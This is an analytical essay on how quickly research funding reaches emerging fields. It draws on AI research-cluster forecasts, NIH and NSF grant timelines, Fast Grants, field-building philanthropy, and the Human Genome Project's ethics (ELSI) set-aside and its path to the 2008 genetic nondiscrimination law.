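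The actual shares were 36.2% for the European Research Council, 35.0% for NSF, 30.7% for China's National Natural Science Foundation, 30.0% for NIH, 26.7% for Japan's main science funder and 21.9% for the European Commission. Rahkovsky and colleagues described the funders' record as only slightly better than chance, which seems a little harsh on the top two. The European Research Council contributed to roughly 109 of the 161 clusters, while a random half would have included about 80, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

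But a funder could count as a contributor while providing very little money. The European Research Council's median share was 0.2% of a cluster's papers, so it could qualify by supporting three papers in a thousand. The Chinese foundation's median was 19.3%. The ranking shows each funder's emphasis within its own portfolio, not total public spending on AI research. Most papers in the full dataset acknowledged no funder, so some funding probably went unrecorded.

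### How good the forecast was

The larger problem is that Rahkovsky and colleagues judged the funders against forecast growth, because the actual growth had not happened yet. Their model gave the most weight to how recent a cluster's papers were, followed by how recently the cluster had reached its peak share of world research. It gave less weight to the number of papers in leading journals and conferences and the age of the cited work. A funder could therefore score well just by supporting young areas that were already growing.

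Forecasters of rare events often use the critical success index, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the total of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. Klavans and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who is right about one storm warning in three and misses half of the storms that come, for a score of 25%. The best storm forecasts made three days ahead score about 25%, and Klavans and colleagues adopted that score as the standard for forecasting research three years ahead.

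When Rahkovsky and colleagues tested their model on earlier years, it scored 17% across all clusters and 19% for AI. The AI score ranged from 8% to 43%, mainly because the clustering method is partly random and produced different AI clusters on different runs.

The model did worse in use. CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) runs a public map of research, which relied on the model for several years. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that only about 10% of the clusters the model flagged went on to grow that fast. In the data ETO used to train a replacement, fewer than 9% of clusters were fast-growing, so the old model may have been only slightly better than guessing. The replacement is a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster.

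There seems to be no published count of how many of the 161 AI clusters had by 2023 grown as forecast. If they did no better than flagged clusters in general, about 16 would have. AI research boomed in those years, so the true number could well be higher. Checking now would be difficult because CSET redrew all the clusters in 2025 and now groups papers by the similarity of their text as well as by citations, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

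This lack of follow-up is common. Klavans and colleagues published ten specific forecasts in 2020 and planned to score them once data for 2021 were available, but Gracia could not find the results. Gracia did find one recent test on AI topics, in which Khanbayov and Kurban set their criteria using papers from 2017 to 2021 and then applied them to 2023–2025. Of the topics they flagged, 27% took off, twice the base rate of 13.5%, and they flagged 63% of all the topics that took off. These figures give a critical success index of about 23%, close to the storm standard.

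A funder can score well overall and still miss the topic that turns out to matter most. The five language clusters that the model ranked highest in 2020 included "text completion" and "neural conversation models", which sound closest to the chatbots that followed, such as ChatGPT, released two and a half years later. NSF had the second-best overall score but supported no more than its median share of papers in either cluster. Only Japan's funder leaned towards conversation models. NSF's limited support may not have mattered much, since companies did a great deal of this work.

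The funders did better on research into AI's problems. Five of the six, all but the Chinese foundation, supported more than their median share of papers in the clusters on bias and fairness and on interpretable machine learning, which tries to explain how models reach their answers. So public funders were already supporting some safety research by 2020, although the study doesn't show how much.

### Growth without extra NIH money

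A topic can also grow quickly without its main funder responding. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, studied 11,539 topics associated with the winners of 405 prizes between 1970 and 2007. They linked a prize to a topic if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way over the previous ten years, measured by papers, citations and the number of scientists joining or staying with the topic.

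The prizewinning topics and the matched ones began to diverge in the year after the prize. Ten years later, the prizewinning topics were producing about 40% more papers a year than the matched ones and attracting 37% more newcomers. Almost half of the newcomers had never published before. The effect was larger when the prize rewarded recent work.

To see whether grants explained this, Jin and colleagues looked at the 2,853 topics for which they had NIH data. Before the prize, these topics had the same NIH support as their matches or slightly less. Afterwards, support stayed flat while the topics grew. The result held when they compared prizewinning topics only with other NIH-funded topics.

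Prizes may not cause the growth. The researchers treat the link as a correlation, and prize committees may be good at noticing topics that are about to take off. The funding measure is also rough. It counts links between NIH grants and papers on a topic, adjusted for the total number of NIH grants, so it could miss larger awards or money from elsewhere. Still, if the number of papers rose and the number of grant links did not, NIH was probably supporting a smaller share of the work ten years after the prize than before it, because researchers had moved into the topic faster than NIH money had.

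### How money can come both early and late

NIH usually made its first grant on a topic years before the topic became large, yet Packalen and Bhattacharya found that NIH support takes seven to ten years to reach its higher level. Both can be true because a first grant needs only one applicant and one favourable decision, while raising the share of papers with NIH funding takes many successful applications and gets harder as more researchers enter the topic.

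The samples also differ. Gracia's 63 topics had all succeeded, and some may have been old subjects that revived, whereas many of Packalen and Bhattacharya's ideas did not succeed. This difference in samples, rather than anything NIH did, may explain part of the disagreement.

*Research Portfolio Analysis and Topic Prominence* (2017) supports the explanation based on end dates. It ranked research topics by prominence, a measure of recent attention, and matched them with American grants. Only 3.7% of the least prominent topics had any funding, compared with 98% of the 136 most prominent. Prominent topics have more researchers to apply for grants, which would explain some of the difference, but they also received much more money per researcher.

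That pattern alone can't show whether funding follows attention or creates it. It is also slightly at odds with the prize study, in which attention grew but NIH support did not. But a prize raises a topic's output by perhaps 40%, which is tiny compared with the gap between the most obscure and most prominent topics in science.

Existing grants can also pay for a new topic before it has a name. When physicists found a practical way to make graphene in 2004, several groups were already working on graphite and could take up the discovery quickly, as Klavans and colleagues describe. Many others moved from subjects such as carbon nanotubes. A search for the word "graphene" would miss any older grants that paid for those first experiments, and so would date the funding too late. Counting only dedicated programmes would date it even later.

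The first grant is the right end date for judging whether anyone could get paid to start work on a subject, but the share of support is a much better measure of whether a field had enough money to train students and keep laboratories open.

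## How long money takes to become research, and research a field

When a funder commits money to a new subject, the people qualified to research it, apart from students, are usually working on something else, often in a laboratory equipped for that other subject. Most grants appear to be too small to cover the cost of switching.

### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated this cost from how scientists responded to targeted NIH funding calls. Each call covered a fairly narrow subject, such as opioid abuse therapy or childhood brain tumours, and offered about $2–3 million.

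Myers scored how closely each call matched the past papers of scientists who could have applied. The algorithm gives a topic more weight the more often a document mentions it and the rarer it is in the literature. To compare two documents, it multiplies their weights for each topic and adds up the results. Other things being equal, a shared topic that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score, so two papers on the same obscure virus rate as far more similar than two papers that both mention cells.

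Scientists were more likely to apply when a call offered more money, but the call's similarity to their past work mattered far more. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the journal's publisher, the AEA, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers compared the two influences, allowing for the number of likely competitors, to work out how much extra money would make up for a worse match.

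Scientists wanted about four times as much expected funding for a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the abstract of an earlier version of the study, which put the extra cost at $1 million a year and described a one-standard-deviation change as "qualitatively small".

Myers illustrates the distance with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), also in rhesus monkeys, would be one standard deviation further away, about as far as NIH applicants move on average. The virologist would need about four times as much funding to find the SIV project as attractive as the dengue trial. If that difference is $1 million a year, the SIV project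 would need about $1.33 million a year, compared with about $330,000 for the dengue trial.

Moving 20 such virologists would cost an extra $20 million a year, or $100 million over five years. All of them would still be testing vaccines in monkeys. A typical call's budget would cover the extra cost of two or three of them for one year. Because these are expected amounts, a funder could in principle get the same effect by quadrupling the chance of winning instead of the size of the grant.

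In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, Myers estimates that it would take about $4 million to get a scientist to change direction by 30%, much more than any common NIH grant pays. Yet scientists often make changes of that size. Presumably most of them do so for reasons other than money, such as a promising result or boredom with the old subject. A breakthrough can give them such a reason. In the study of scientific prizes described earlier, researchers moved into prizewinning topics without any rise in NIH support.

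NIH staff told Myers that they often used targeted calls to fill gaps where the agency had no active grants, and researchers had probably found those areas less attractive to begin with. The estimate may therefore be too high for a subject that scientists already want to work on. The figures are a better guide to the cost of staffing a neglected subject, which safety research on a new technology may well be.

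Targeted calls change what scientists study, at least for a while. Myers compared applicants who had equally good proposals but different chances of winning because of unrelated budget constraints. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the subject of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A standard NIH grant lasts about that long, so a single call may redirect scientists only until the money runs out. But the calls also seem to attract more productive scientists, which Myers thinks may more than make up for the extra cost. Myers knew of no grant meant simply to help a laboratory change subject.

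### From application to first paper

The wait for an NIH grant can be considerably longer than the seven to ten months in the agency's chart. *Timelines & Due Dates*, from NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, gives 8 to 20 months from the due date for applications that succeed on the first try. NIAID's *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council* says most applications reach the advisory council at about seven months, which means much of the variation must arise after that.

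In those later months, according to NIH's *Why Does It Take Time After Advisory Council* (2026), staff work out how much money is left for the year, check for conflicts of interest and overlapping grants, and balance the new awards against the rest of the institute's portfolio. Unsuccessful applicants generally get an automated message about 14 months after the council date, which would be about 21 months after they applied.

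NSF reports faster decisions. Its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan and FY 2025 Annual Performance Report* gives an average of 5.83 months from submission to decision in fiscal year 2021 and 6.49 months in 2025, against a target of six. But this average includes rejections, and awards may take much longer. In *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal (2026) quotes an official at a university where successful NSF proposals had waited an average of 395 days. That is probably an extreme case, since NSF had made only 2,179 awards by early July 2026, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in fiscal years 2021 to 2024.

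Once the money arrives, laboratories need time to spend it. In *Science, Interrupted*, Tham (2020) used university payment records to show that spending from a standard NIH grant climbs during the first year and then levels off. Laboratories can lose staff if a renewal is late. At the lowest point, laboratories with only one such grant whose renewal came more than 30 days late were spending 94% less than uninterrupted laboratories, mostly because they paid less to staff. Their spending caught up about nine months after the old grant expired. Laboratories with several grants kept their spending steady, so a late renewal probably does the most harm in a young field where people have only one grant.

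In *Publication rates from biomedical and behavioral and social science R01s*, Riley, Bibb and colleagues (2020) examined 27,016 NIH grants awarded from 2008 to 2014. The first paper linked to a grant appeared an average of 15.2 months after the project started. The average was 22.4 months for behavioural and social science grants and 13.6 months for the rest. Adding the overall average to NIAID's range for the time from application deadline to award gives roughly two to three years from the deadline to the first paper.

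The 15-month figure probably understates how long new research takes. Grantees can link a paper to a grant even if the two are only loosely related, and Riley and colleagues excluded nearly 16,000 papers published before the grants they credited had started. Clinical research can be much slower. *Fate of Protocols Submitted to a French National Funding Scheme* found that projects took a median of 6.33 years to publish, and that funding from the scheme made no detectable difference to that time.

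All of these figures apply only where qualified people already exist. In *Association of publication record and independent NIH funding*, Michelson (2022) followed 6,744 people who had won NIH career development awards, which support researchers who don't yet run their own projects. Of these, 3,943 later won a standard research grant, after a median of 5.6 years. A funder that starts with trainees may therefore wait most of a decade before those trainees can lead research and train others.

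### Fast Grants in 2020

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a private programme called Fast Grants cut the wait for a funding decision to two days. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen came up with it during a five-minute call in March 2020 (Fortune, 2023). Researchers were then waiting to hear whether they could redirect their federal grants to COVID work. Fast Grants opened about ten days after its founders thought of it (RealKM, 2021).

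Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money* describes the terms of the grants. Scientists at academic institutions could apply for $10,000 to $500,000, and reviewers decided within 48 hours. The work had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months, and grantees had to post their results as preprints, drafts released before peer review. Otherwise they could spend the money as they liked.

The founders expected a few hundred applications at most and received 4,000 in the first week. Research Money's *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results* reports that they dealt with the first batch over the Easter weekend. During 2020 they raised more than $50 million and made more than 260 grants.

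One Fast Grant went to SalivaDirect, a saliva-based COVID test developed at Yale University. Its developers could not get timely funding from Yale's School of Public Health, although the university has an endowment of more than $30 billion. Cowen gave this example in Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), which also reports a survey of recipients. In it, 32% said the grant had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it.

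The 64% figure is high but hard to rely on, because recipients were telling a funder how useful its money had been. They may also have underestimated their chances of finding money elsewhere. A better test would have been to follow applicants who narrowly missed out and see how many did the work anyway.

Fast Grants also had an unusually easy job. Nobody needed persuading that the virus mattered, so recognition took no time. Only scientists already working on COVID could apply, so the programme didn't have to pay anyone to change subject. Many of them had presumably moved from research on other viruses, a short distance by Myers's measure, and already had suitable equipment and staff. The six-month rule favoured projects that were nearly ready to start.

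Public agencies could also move quickly in these conditions, as NIH did with its COVID funding calls. NSF's *Merit Review Process* (2023) attributes part of a rise in the agency's awards in fiscal year 2020 to a jump in RAPID grants for pandemic research. In a subject with no trained researchers, cutting a funding decision from ten months to two days would save about ten months, but training people would still take years.

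### How long a new field takes to become established

In a study published on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment examined these longer delays in ten academic fields that each aimed to develop a technology. They dated a field's origin to the first year anyone deliberately worked on its technology. They counted the field as established once it could attract money and expertise without relying on a small group of people or funders. In practice, they looked for steady funding from varied sources, many research groups applying for it, and broad agreement on the field's main problems.

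By their judgement, eight of the ten fields had become established: AI, cultured meat, DNA nanotechnology, fusion power, genetic circuits, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and solid-state batteries. These fields took a median of 18 years from origin to establishment. In ascending order, the times were 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. The other two fields, atomically precise manufacturing and a programme of research on reversing ageing, had not become established, one after 31 years and the other after 40.

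These times are much longer than funding lags because they usually begin well before any breakthrough. Quantum computing was a small theoretical subject until 1994, when Peter Shor found an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used encryption. The American government issued its first public call for research proposals in 1996, a funding lag of two years. Snodin and Kinniment also chose 1996 as the year the field became established, so in this case they counted the arrival of government money as part of becoming established.

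Money alone didn't establish a field. Before they became established, all eight successful fields had at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) from funders willing to accept failure, some of them for more than ten years. But the two fields that had not become established had also received that much for a decade or more. They lacked early prototypes and acceptance by mainstream scientists, though two fields are weak evidence of which obstacle mattered.

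The longest and shortest times depend heavily on the choice of origin year. For cultured meat, Snodin and Kinniment counted from about 1950, because they believed Willem van Eelen had begun working on it then, to 2013, when Mark Post presented a laboratory-grown burger at a televised tasting. That gave 63 years. Counting from a 2005 roadmap for large-scale production would give eight.

Genetic circuits are sets of genes engineered to switch one another on and off. The field became established five years after the first deliberate work on it, around the turn of the century. But it depended on laboratory techniques and knowledge of cells that biologists had been building up since the 1970s, and counting from then would lengthen the time to about 25 years. A reader suggested that the study had counted from the idea for cultured meat but from the start of work for genetic circuits. Snodin replied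 that both dates referred to the start of work.

The median is less sensitive. If cultured meat took eight years and genetic circuits took 25, the median would still be 18. Changing only the cultured meat figure would lower it to 16.5, and changing only the genetic circuits figure would raise it to 22.

All the figures also rest on limited research. Snodin and Kinniment usually spent 10 to 20 hours on a field, relying heavily on Wikipedia and web searches. They favoured large fields that were easy to research, and they warn that large fields may take particularly long to become established. Their sample omits small successful fields and forgotten failures, so 18 years is at best a rough guide to how long a prominent technology takes to build a lasting research community.

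Funders may also have little control over when a field starts. *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that each depended on a new method or tool, while more funding was not a common factor. The smaller study fits this fairly well, since relevant advances in fabrication came roughly 10 to 25 years before establishment in five of its eight successful fields. But someone has to pay for the tools too, and Krauss studied only fields that emerged, so the results can't show how many useful tools led nowhere because nobody paid for the next step.

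### What philanthropists have done to build fields

In research for Coefficient Giving, Luke Muehlhauser examined how funders had tried to help young fields grow. He concluded that they had already tried most of the obvious methods and that these often worked (*Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, 2017). For an academic field, these methods include paying for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and issuing calls for proposals.

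Bioethics was the case Muehlhauser studied most thoroughly. From the 1960s, heart transplants and other new treatments raised ethical questions, as did scandals over research on patients. American doctors had traditionally been the authorities on medical ethics, but most didn't want to spend time on these questions. Theologians, philosophers and other scholars began to work on them full time.

Philanthropists gave these scholars places to work. The Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, individual donors and a federal humanities agency. It hired researchers, ran workshops, brought in visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years.

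When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already done enough work to be seen as the experts. Early staff of the Georgetown institute wrote the Belmont Report, an influential statement of principles for research on people, and the textbook that many medical schools adopted. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. The Hastings Center got its money about two years after the first human heart transplant in December 1967, and the change in what doctors learned took up to 15 more years.

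Muehlhauser thought the funders had done the obvious things and "got lucky" with how much influence the field gained. Part of the luck was that American legislators and judges had to look beyond the medical profession for advice on ethics. The historian Robert Baker, whose account Muehlhauser found the most convincing, argues that this was because the American Medical Association had for decades left ethical judgements to individual doctors. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier experts.

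The same grants might therefore achieve much less where an established profession already claims the subject. Relations with scientists in neighbouring fields also matter. Muehlhauser thought that advocates of cryonics, freezing dead bodies in the hope of reviving them, may have slowed their field's growth by courting the public before doing much science and by disparaging cryobiologists. He thought molecular nanotechnology had a similar problem with chemists.

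Muehlhauser's method of choosing cases makes it hard to say how often such grants succeed. Muehlhauser drew candidates from histories of philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and personal knowledge, and favoured those that resembled the young field of research on risks from advanced AI and had useful written histories. People rarely write histories of institutes or conference series that closed within a few years. The cases are good evidence that workshops, fellowships and research centres can help a field grow, but estimating the success rate would require a list of all the fields that funders tried to start, including those that failed early.

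## The Human Genome Project and its ethics budget

The first major bioethics institute opened after surgeons had begun transplanting hearts. With the Human Genome Project, the American government tried to fund ethics research before the scientists had finished their work. The project ran from 1990 to 2003 and set out to map and sequence all human DNA. Its budget included a set-aside, a fixed share of a technology programme's money reserved for studying the technology's risks or social effects. The set-aside funded research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI).

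NIH issued its first call for research on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) in March 1989, 14 years before scientists completed the human genome sequence. The early research helped bring about some narrow protections against genetic discrimination in the 1990s, but a broad federal law didn't follow until 2008, five years after the sequence was complete. Politics took up most of the 19 years between the call and the law.

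### From the first meetings to a budget line

Biologists had some of the basic tools long before anyone proposed the project. Two groups published methods for sequencing DNA in 1977. In 1980 the geneticist David Botstein and others explained how to map human genes by tracking inherited markers through families. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, was paying for such a map by November 1980, while NIH turned down several attempts to get it to build one.

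Cook-Deegan's *The Human Genome Project* traces the idea of sequencing the human genome to a workshop at the University of California, Santa Cruz, on 24 and 25 May 1985. The university's chancellor, Robert Sinsheimer, wanted to open an institute to do the work, but he never found a donor. Late that year Charles DeLisi, who ran health research at the Department of Energy, had a similar idea. The department, which had long studied how radiation damages genes, held its own workshop in Santa Fe in March 1986. When molecular biologists discussed the plan at a conference in June, Walter Gilbert, one of the inventors of sequencing, put the cost at about $3 billion. Many of them disliked the plan and feared for their own grants.

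DeLisi went ahead anyway and moved $4.5 million into genome research within the department's 1987 budget. The department asked for $12 million for fiscal year 1988. NIH got its first dedicated genome money, $17.2 million, in December 1987.

That was 31 months after the Santa Cruz workshop and 21 months after the one in Santa Fe. But the workshops were discussions, not technical advances. The funding lag was about seven years from the 1980 paper on gene mapping and ten years from the sequencing methods. These figures are somewhat unfair to NIH, because biologists could not handle very long pieces of DNA until the early to mid-1980s. The lag was about three years from a 1984 method for separating such pieces.

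### An ethics budget from a press conference

Securing money for ethics research took much less persuasion. Juengst (1996), in *Self-Critical Federal Science?*, describes a press conference on 1 October 1988 with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA and the new head of NIH's genome office. Answering a reporter's question, Watson committed 3 to 5% of the project's budget to studying its social effects. Expert reports had already discussed the ethical issues, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for work on them. The commitment surprised everyone, including the congressional subcommittee that funded NIH.

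In the table, the dates for the science come from Cook-Deegan and those for the ethics programme come from *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022).

| Date | Step | Months since Santa Cruz | Months since Watson's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1985 | Santa Cruz workshop | 0 | |
| March 1986 | Santa Fe workshop | 10 | |
| December 1987 | First dedicated NIH genome money | 31 | |
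| October 1988 | Watson announces the ethics budget | 41 | 0 |
| January 1989 | NIH sets up an ethics working group | 44 | 3 |
| March 1989 | First call for ELSI research | 46 | 5 |
| September 1989 | Working group first meets | 52 | 11 |
| October 1990 | Project officially begins | 65 | 24 |
| September 1991 | NIH has funded 25 ELSI grants and ten conferences | 76 | 35 |

Ethics funding was set aside unusually early, but it still came almost two years after the science funding. NIH's general medical institute invited applications for research on gene mapping and related computing in May 1987, 22 months before the first ELSI call. The first ELSI budget was for the fiscal year that began in October 1989, 22 months after the first dedicated genome money.

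The ethics funding was proactive for the complete human sequence, which was more than a decade away, but reactive for genetic testing. Screening for sickle-cell disease had caused trouble in the 1970s, and researchers had found a marker for Huntington's disease in 1983. Watson said that the problems already existed "independent of the genome program".

NIH spent $1.5 million on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of genome research in fiscal year 1990, or 3% of its genome budget. The share rose to 4.7% in 1991 and averaged 5.1% over the next four years, according to the *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program* by NHGRI, NIH's genome institute. The Department of Energy had planned no ethics budget but agreed to contribute 3% of its genome money after Senator Al Gore questioned an official about the lack of one at a 1989 hearing.

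In June 1993 Congress set the NIH share by law at "not less than 5 percent". By then Watson had resigned, so the law protected a promise that a later director might have dropped. NHGRI's *A Review and Analysis of the ELSI Research Programs* (2000) puts total spending by the end of fiscal year 1999 at more than $58 million for NIH and about $18.2 million for the Department of Energy.

A fixed share grows with the research budget. NIH's ELSI spending quadrupled to $6.3 million between 1990 and 1995 without a separate funding fight each year. But a fixed share provides the least money at the start, when a head start should matter most.

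### What the head start produced

The money created a research community. NIH received just over 20 ELSI applications in the first year and then about 75 a year. By early 1996, NIH had funded 126 projects and related activities, which had produced more than 150 articles and books. Dolan and colleagues say that before the programme there was virtually no literature to help anyone think about the social effects of a new technology, apart from some narrow assessments and sociological studies.

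The advisers who reviewed the programme for NHGRI in 2000 found that the agencies had no effective way to track what came out of a grant once it ended, so any estimate of what the $76 million achieved is largely guesswork. They also thought that some of the early projects had done little more than identify issues and stimulate discussion among ELSI researchers.

Cystic fibrosis was an early test of whether a standing ethics budget could keep up with the science. Researchers identified the gene in 1989, which made it possible to screen healthy people who might pass the disease on to their children. The ELSI working group brought experts together in September 1990, NIH issued a call for proposals in April 1991, and eight institutions started work in 1992 with a combined $1 million.

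By early 1993 the test had become much cheaper, it could detect 90 to 95% of carriers instead of about 70%, and much of the debate had subsided. Hanna (1995), in *The Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications Program*, concluded that the studies would help genetic counsellors but came too late to contribute much to policy. The working group did not have to find money, because it had a reserved budget, but it still had to notice the problem, agree on a response and wait for the grants process.

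Juengst was more positive. While the studies were under way, the main professional society for human genetics urged caution about screening. The studies also set a precedent for testing how genetic results affect people psychologically, and NIH's cancer institute soon followed it. These are real gains, but Juengst had run NIH's ELSI branch from 1990 to 1994 and had an interest in defending it.

Work on a less prominent problem went better. Geneticists often study large families, and existing rules for research on people didn't cover how to recruit relatives or protect their privacy when publishing a family tree. Scientists and patients' groups raised this at an ELSI conference in February 1991. Participants at a second meeting, in June 1992, found that research teams had adopted contradictory practices. In 1993 NIH's office for protecting research subjects added a chapter on family studies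 to the guidebook it sends to every American research ethics board.

That took about two years, and the subject had never been on the working group's list of priorities. The process probably moved quickly because the office that needed the advice was inside NIH and could issue guidance without a new law.

### From insurance research to the 2008 law

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. Dolan and colleagues list it among the concrete results of ELSI research, but they don't trace how the research led to the law. Records from the 1990s show many of the early steps.

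Several grants dealt with insurance. NIH paid for a project at Case Western Reserve University on access to health care and one at the University of Florida on how new tests would affect insurers. In a third, researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked people with genetic conditions about privacy and their experiences with health insurance. In January 1991 the ELSI working group set up a task force on insurance, which included insurers, consumer groups and some of the researchers with grants.

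The task force reported in May 1993, drawing heavily on the grantees' work. It recommended basic health care for everyone, whatever their past, present or future health. Nancy Wexler, the psychologist who chaired the working group, briefed Hillary Clinton on the proposals at an awards dinner. The Clinton administration included them in its 1993 health reform bill, which failed.

The 2008 law departed from the task force's proposal by treating genetic information differently from other medical information. The task force thought this distinction made little sense, since most diseases have both genetic and environmental causes. The law protects a healthy woman with a gene linked to breast cancer, but not a man with high cholesterol.

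A more direct precursor was a workshop that the working group held on 11 July 1995 with the National Action Plan on Breast Cancer, a public-private partnership. The organisers then published recommendations specifically on genetic discrimination in health insurance. Members of Congress soon introduced several bills, including Representative Louise Slaughter's Genetic Information Nondiscrimination in Health Insurance Act. Although NHGRI has an interest in claiming more influence, it says only that the recommendations "were considered" in drafting a number of the bills.

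In April 1991 the working group held a meeting on the new Americans with Disabilities Act, then asked the agency that enforces the act in the workplace to cover genetic discrimination. The agency included none of the group's recommendations in its regulations. After years of negotiation involving ELSI researchers, it reversed its position in March 1995, when companies were beginning to develop commercial tests for inherited breast cancer risk. A 1996 health insurance law prevented insurers from treating a genetic risk as a pre-existing condition in people without symptoms.

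The Senate passed versions of the broader law without opposition in 2003 and 2005, but neither got a vote in the House, and business groups lobbied against them. The House passed a version in 2007, after the Democrats had won control, and President George W. Bush signed the final version in May 2008.

Getting from the insurance task force to the law took a little over 17 years, with four and a half before the 1995 recommendations and almost 13 after. Earlier or larger research grants would therefore have saved little time.

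Breast cancer groups also wanted the law, and members of Congress had worried about genetic discrimination since the start of the project. Francis Collins, who replaced Watson in 1993, had helped search for a breast cancer gene and felt personally responsible for exposing women to discrimination. Congress would probably have acted eventually without the ELSI programme. The programme most plausibly contributed by having experts and specific proposals ready by 1995, which may have mattered more for the early protections than for the 2008 law.

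### Critics paid by the project they study

Some scientists thought the programme wasted research money and would alarm the public. Some critics of the project thought its leaders were buying off people who might otherwise cause trouble, and one campaign group, the Council for Responsible Genetics, refused to apply for grants to stay independent.

Lori Andrews, a law professor who later chaired the working group, reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted a group that would talk endlessly and achieve nothing, and that he wanted the former child star Shirley Temple Black to lead it. The remark is second-hand, and Watson liked to provoke people. Colleagues who helped him set up the programme told Hanna that he sincerely believed in it, and he had insisted on including a biologist who was sceptical of the whole project.

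Juengst argued that the grants process protected researchers, because they chose their own questions and outside reviewers judged the proposals. Several grantees later criticised the Human Genome Project's priorities and the way its scientists promoted it. One geneticist said the programme "feeds the dogs that bite it". The one firm limit Juengst admitted was that the programme would not pay anyone to ask whether the project was worth its cost.

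Population geneticists proposed a follow-up project to collect DNA from 500 isolated indigenous peoples. At a workshop in March 1993, a historian with ELSI funding correctly predicted that the plan would meet political opposition in poorer countries. NIH and the Department of Energy declined to back it. The case shows that ethics research could slow science down, but it is weak evidence that ELSI researchers could have stopped work that mattered to their funder, because this was a separate project and holding it up did not harm the genome programme.

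The working group had less protection than the grantees. In early 1996, Collins vetoed its plan for a collection of essays on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned as chair in February, complaining of interference in the group's budget and public positions. She also accused Collins of adding a genome scientist to the group without its consent. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions, but said its autonomy had to be limited because it was not a free-standing commission.

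In April, Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy appointed the Joint NIH/DOE Committee to review the arrangement. In December 1996 the committee concluded that the working group's task was too broad for any single body. It reported that people had raised serious concerns about the group's lack of resources and independence. Some had also complained that NIH staff withheld essential information, but others disagreed, and the committee chose not to settle the dispute. It recommended moving policy work to the office of the Secretary of Health and Human Services, who oversees NIH. The working group's remaining members resigned, and the group had stopped work by 1997.

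Dolan and colleagues suggest that Collins may have wanted to get rid of a group that was setting its own agenda, or that the review may simply have moved policy work to a more suitable place. Later events fit both explanations. The NIH groups that replaced the original one mostly reviewed grants and suggested priorities, and a new committee advising the Secretary on genetic testing began in June 1998, about 18 months after the review.

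The committee wanted the research grants to stay within the genome project, where ELSI researchers would be close to the science. The dispute supports treating the grants differently from policy work, because NIH's control was a serious problem for a group that wanted to speak publicly about policy, but there is much less evidence that it distorted the grants. Being close to the science did not guarantee cooperation. NIH's own ELSI Research Advisors wrote in their *Report to the National Advisory Council for Human Genome Research* (2005) that some ELSI researchers still feared interference and some geneticists still saw ethics as a source of needless hurdles.

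### From findings to policy

In April 1992 a House committee reported that the ELSI programmes had no process for turning research into recommendations for Congress, and it called for an independent advisory commission. Hanna agreed that the lack of such a process was the basic flaw. The working group had seven members, little staff and no authority. Grantees published in academic journals that few policymakers read. Because researchers proposed the projects, only people who could write a grant application had much say in what the programme studied.

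Hanna's model was a presidential commission of the early 1980s whose report on gene therapy had led NIH to set up a system for reviewing such therapy. Juengst replied that the lack of a single official route was a strength. Decisions about genetics are spread among legislators, regulators, insurers and doctors, so he wanted a lasting network of researchers who could take their findings to whoever was making the decision. He called this an "un-commission". The insurance task force and the guidance on family studies had both worked roughly this way.

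Congress had created its own biomedical ethics committee in 1985, but it collapsed over disagreements about abortion without issuing a report.

Juengst's approach worked reasonably well when a regulator or professional body could act alone, but less well when nobody was responsible for collecting the findings. In 2005 the ELSI Research Advisors were still complaining that results didn't reach policymakers in a usable form. By then several official committees were advising on genetics, but none knew the research well enough to use it consistently.

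Dolan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to require every ELSI programme to show a direct effect on policy. They would rather have funders state clearly who is responsible for passing on the findings, and either train researchers to do it or give the job to someone else. Their approach seems better. A good study of insurance law still has value if Congress ignores it, but someone should be responsible for telling Congress about it.

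### How large the share should be

The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews as chair in 1996, thought it absurd to spend 95% on mapping and sequencing and 5% on the consequences. He suggested a 50:50 split, because scientists were learning to diagnose genetic diseases much faster than they could treat them.

At the start, there were too few researchers to spend half the budget on ethics. If $1.5 million was 3% of the 1990 budget, the total was about $50 million. Half of that would have been $25 million, or more than $1 million for each of the roughly 20 applications NIH received in the first year.

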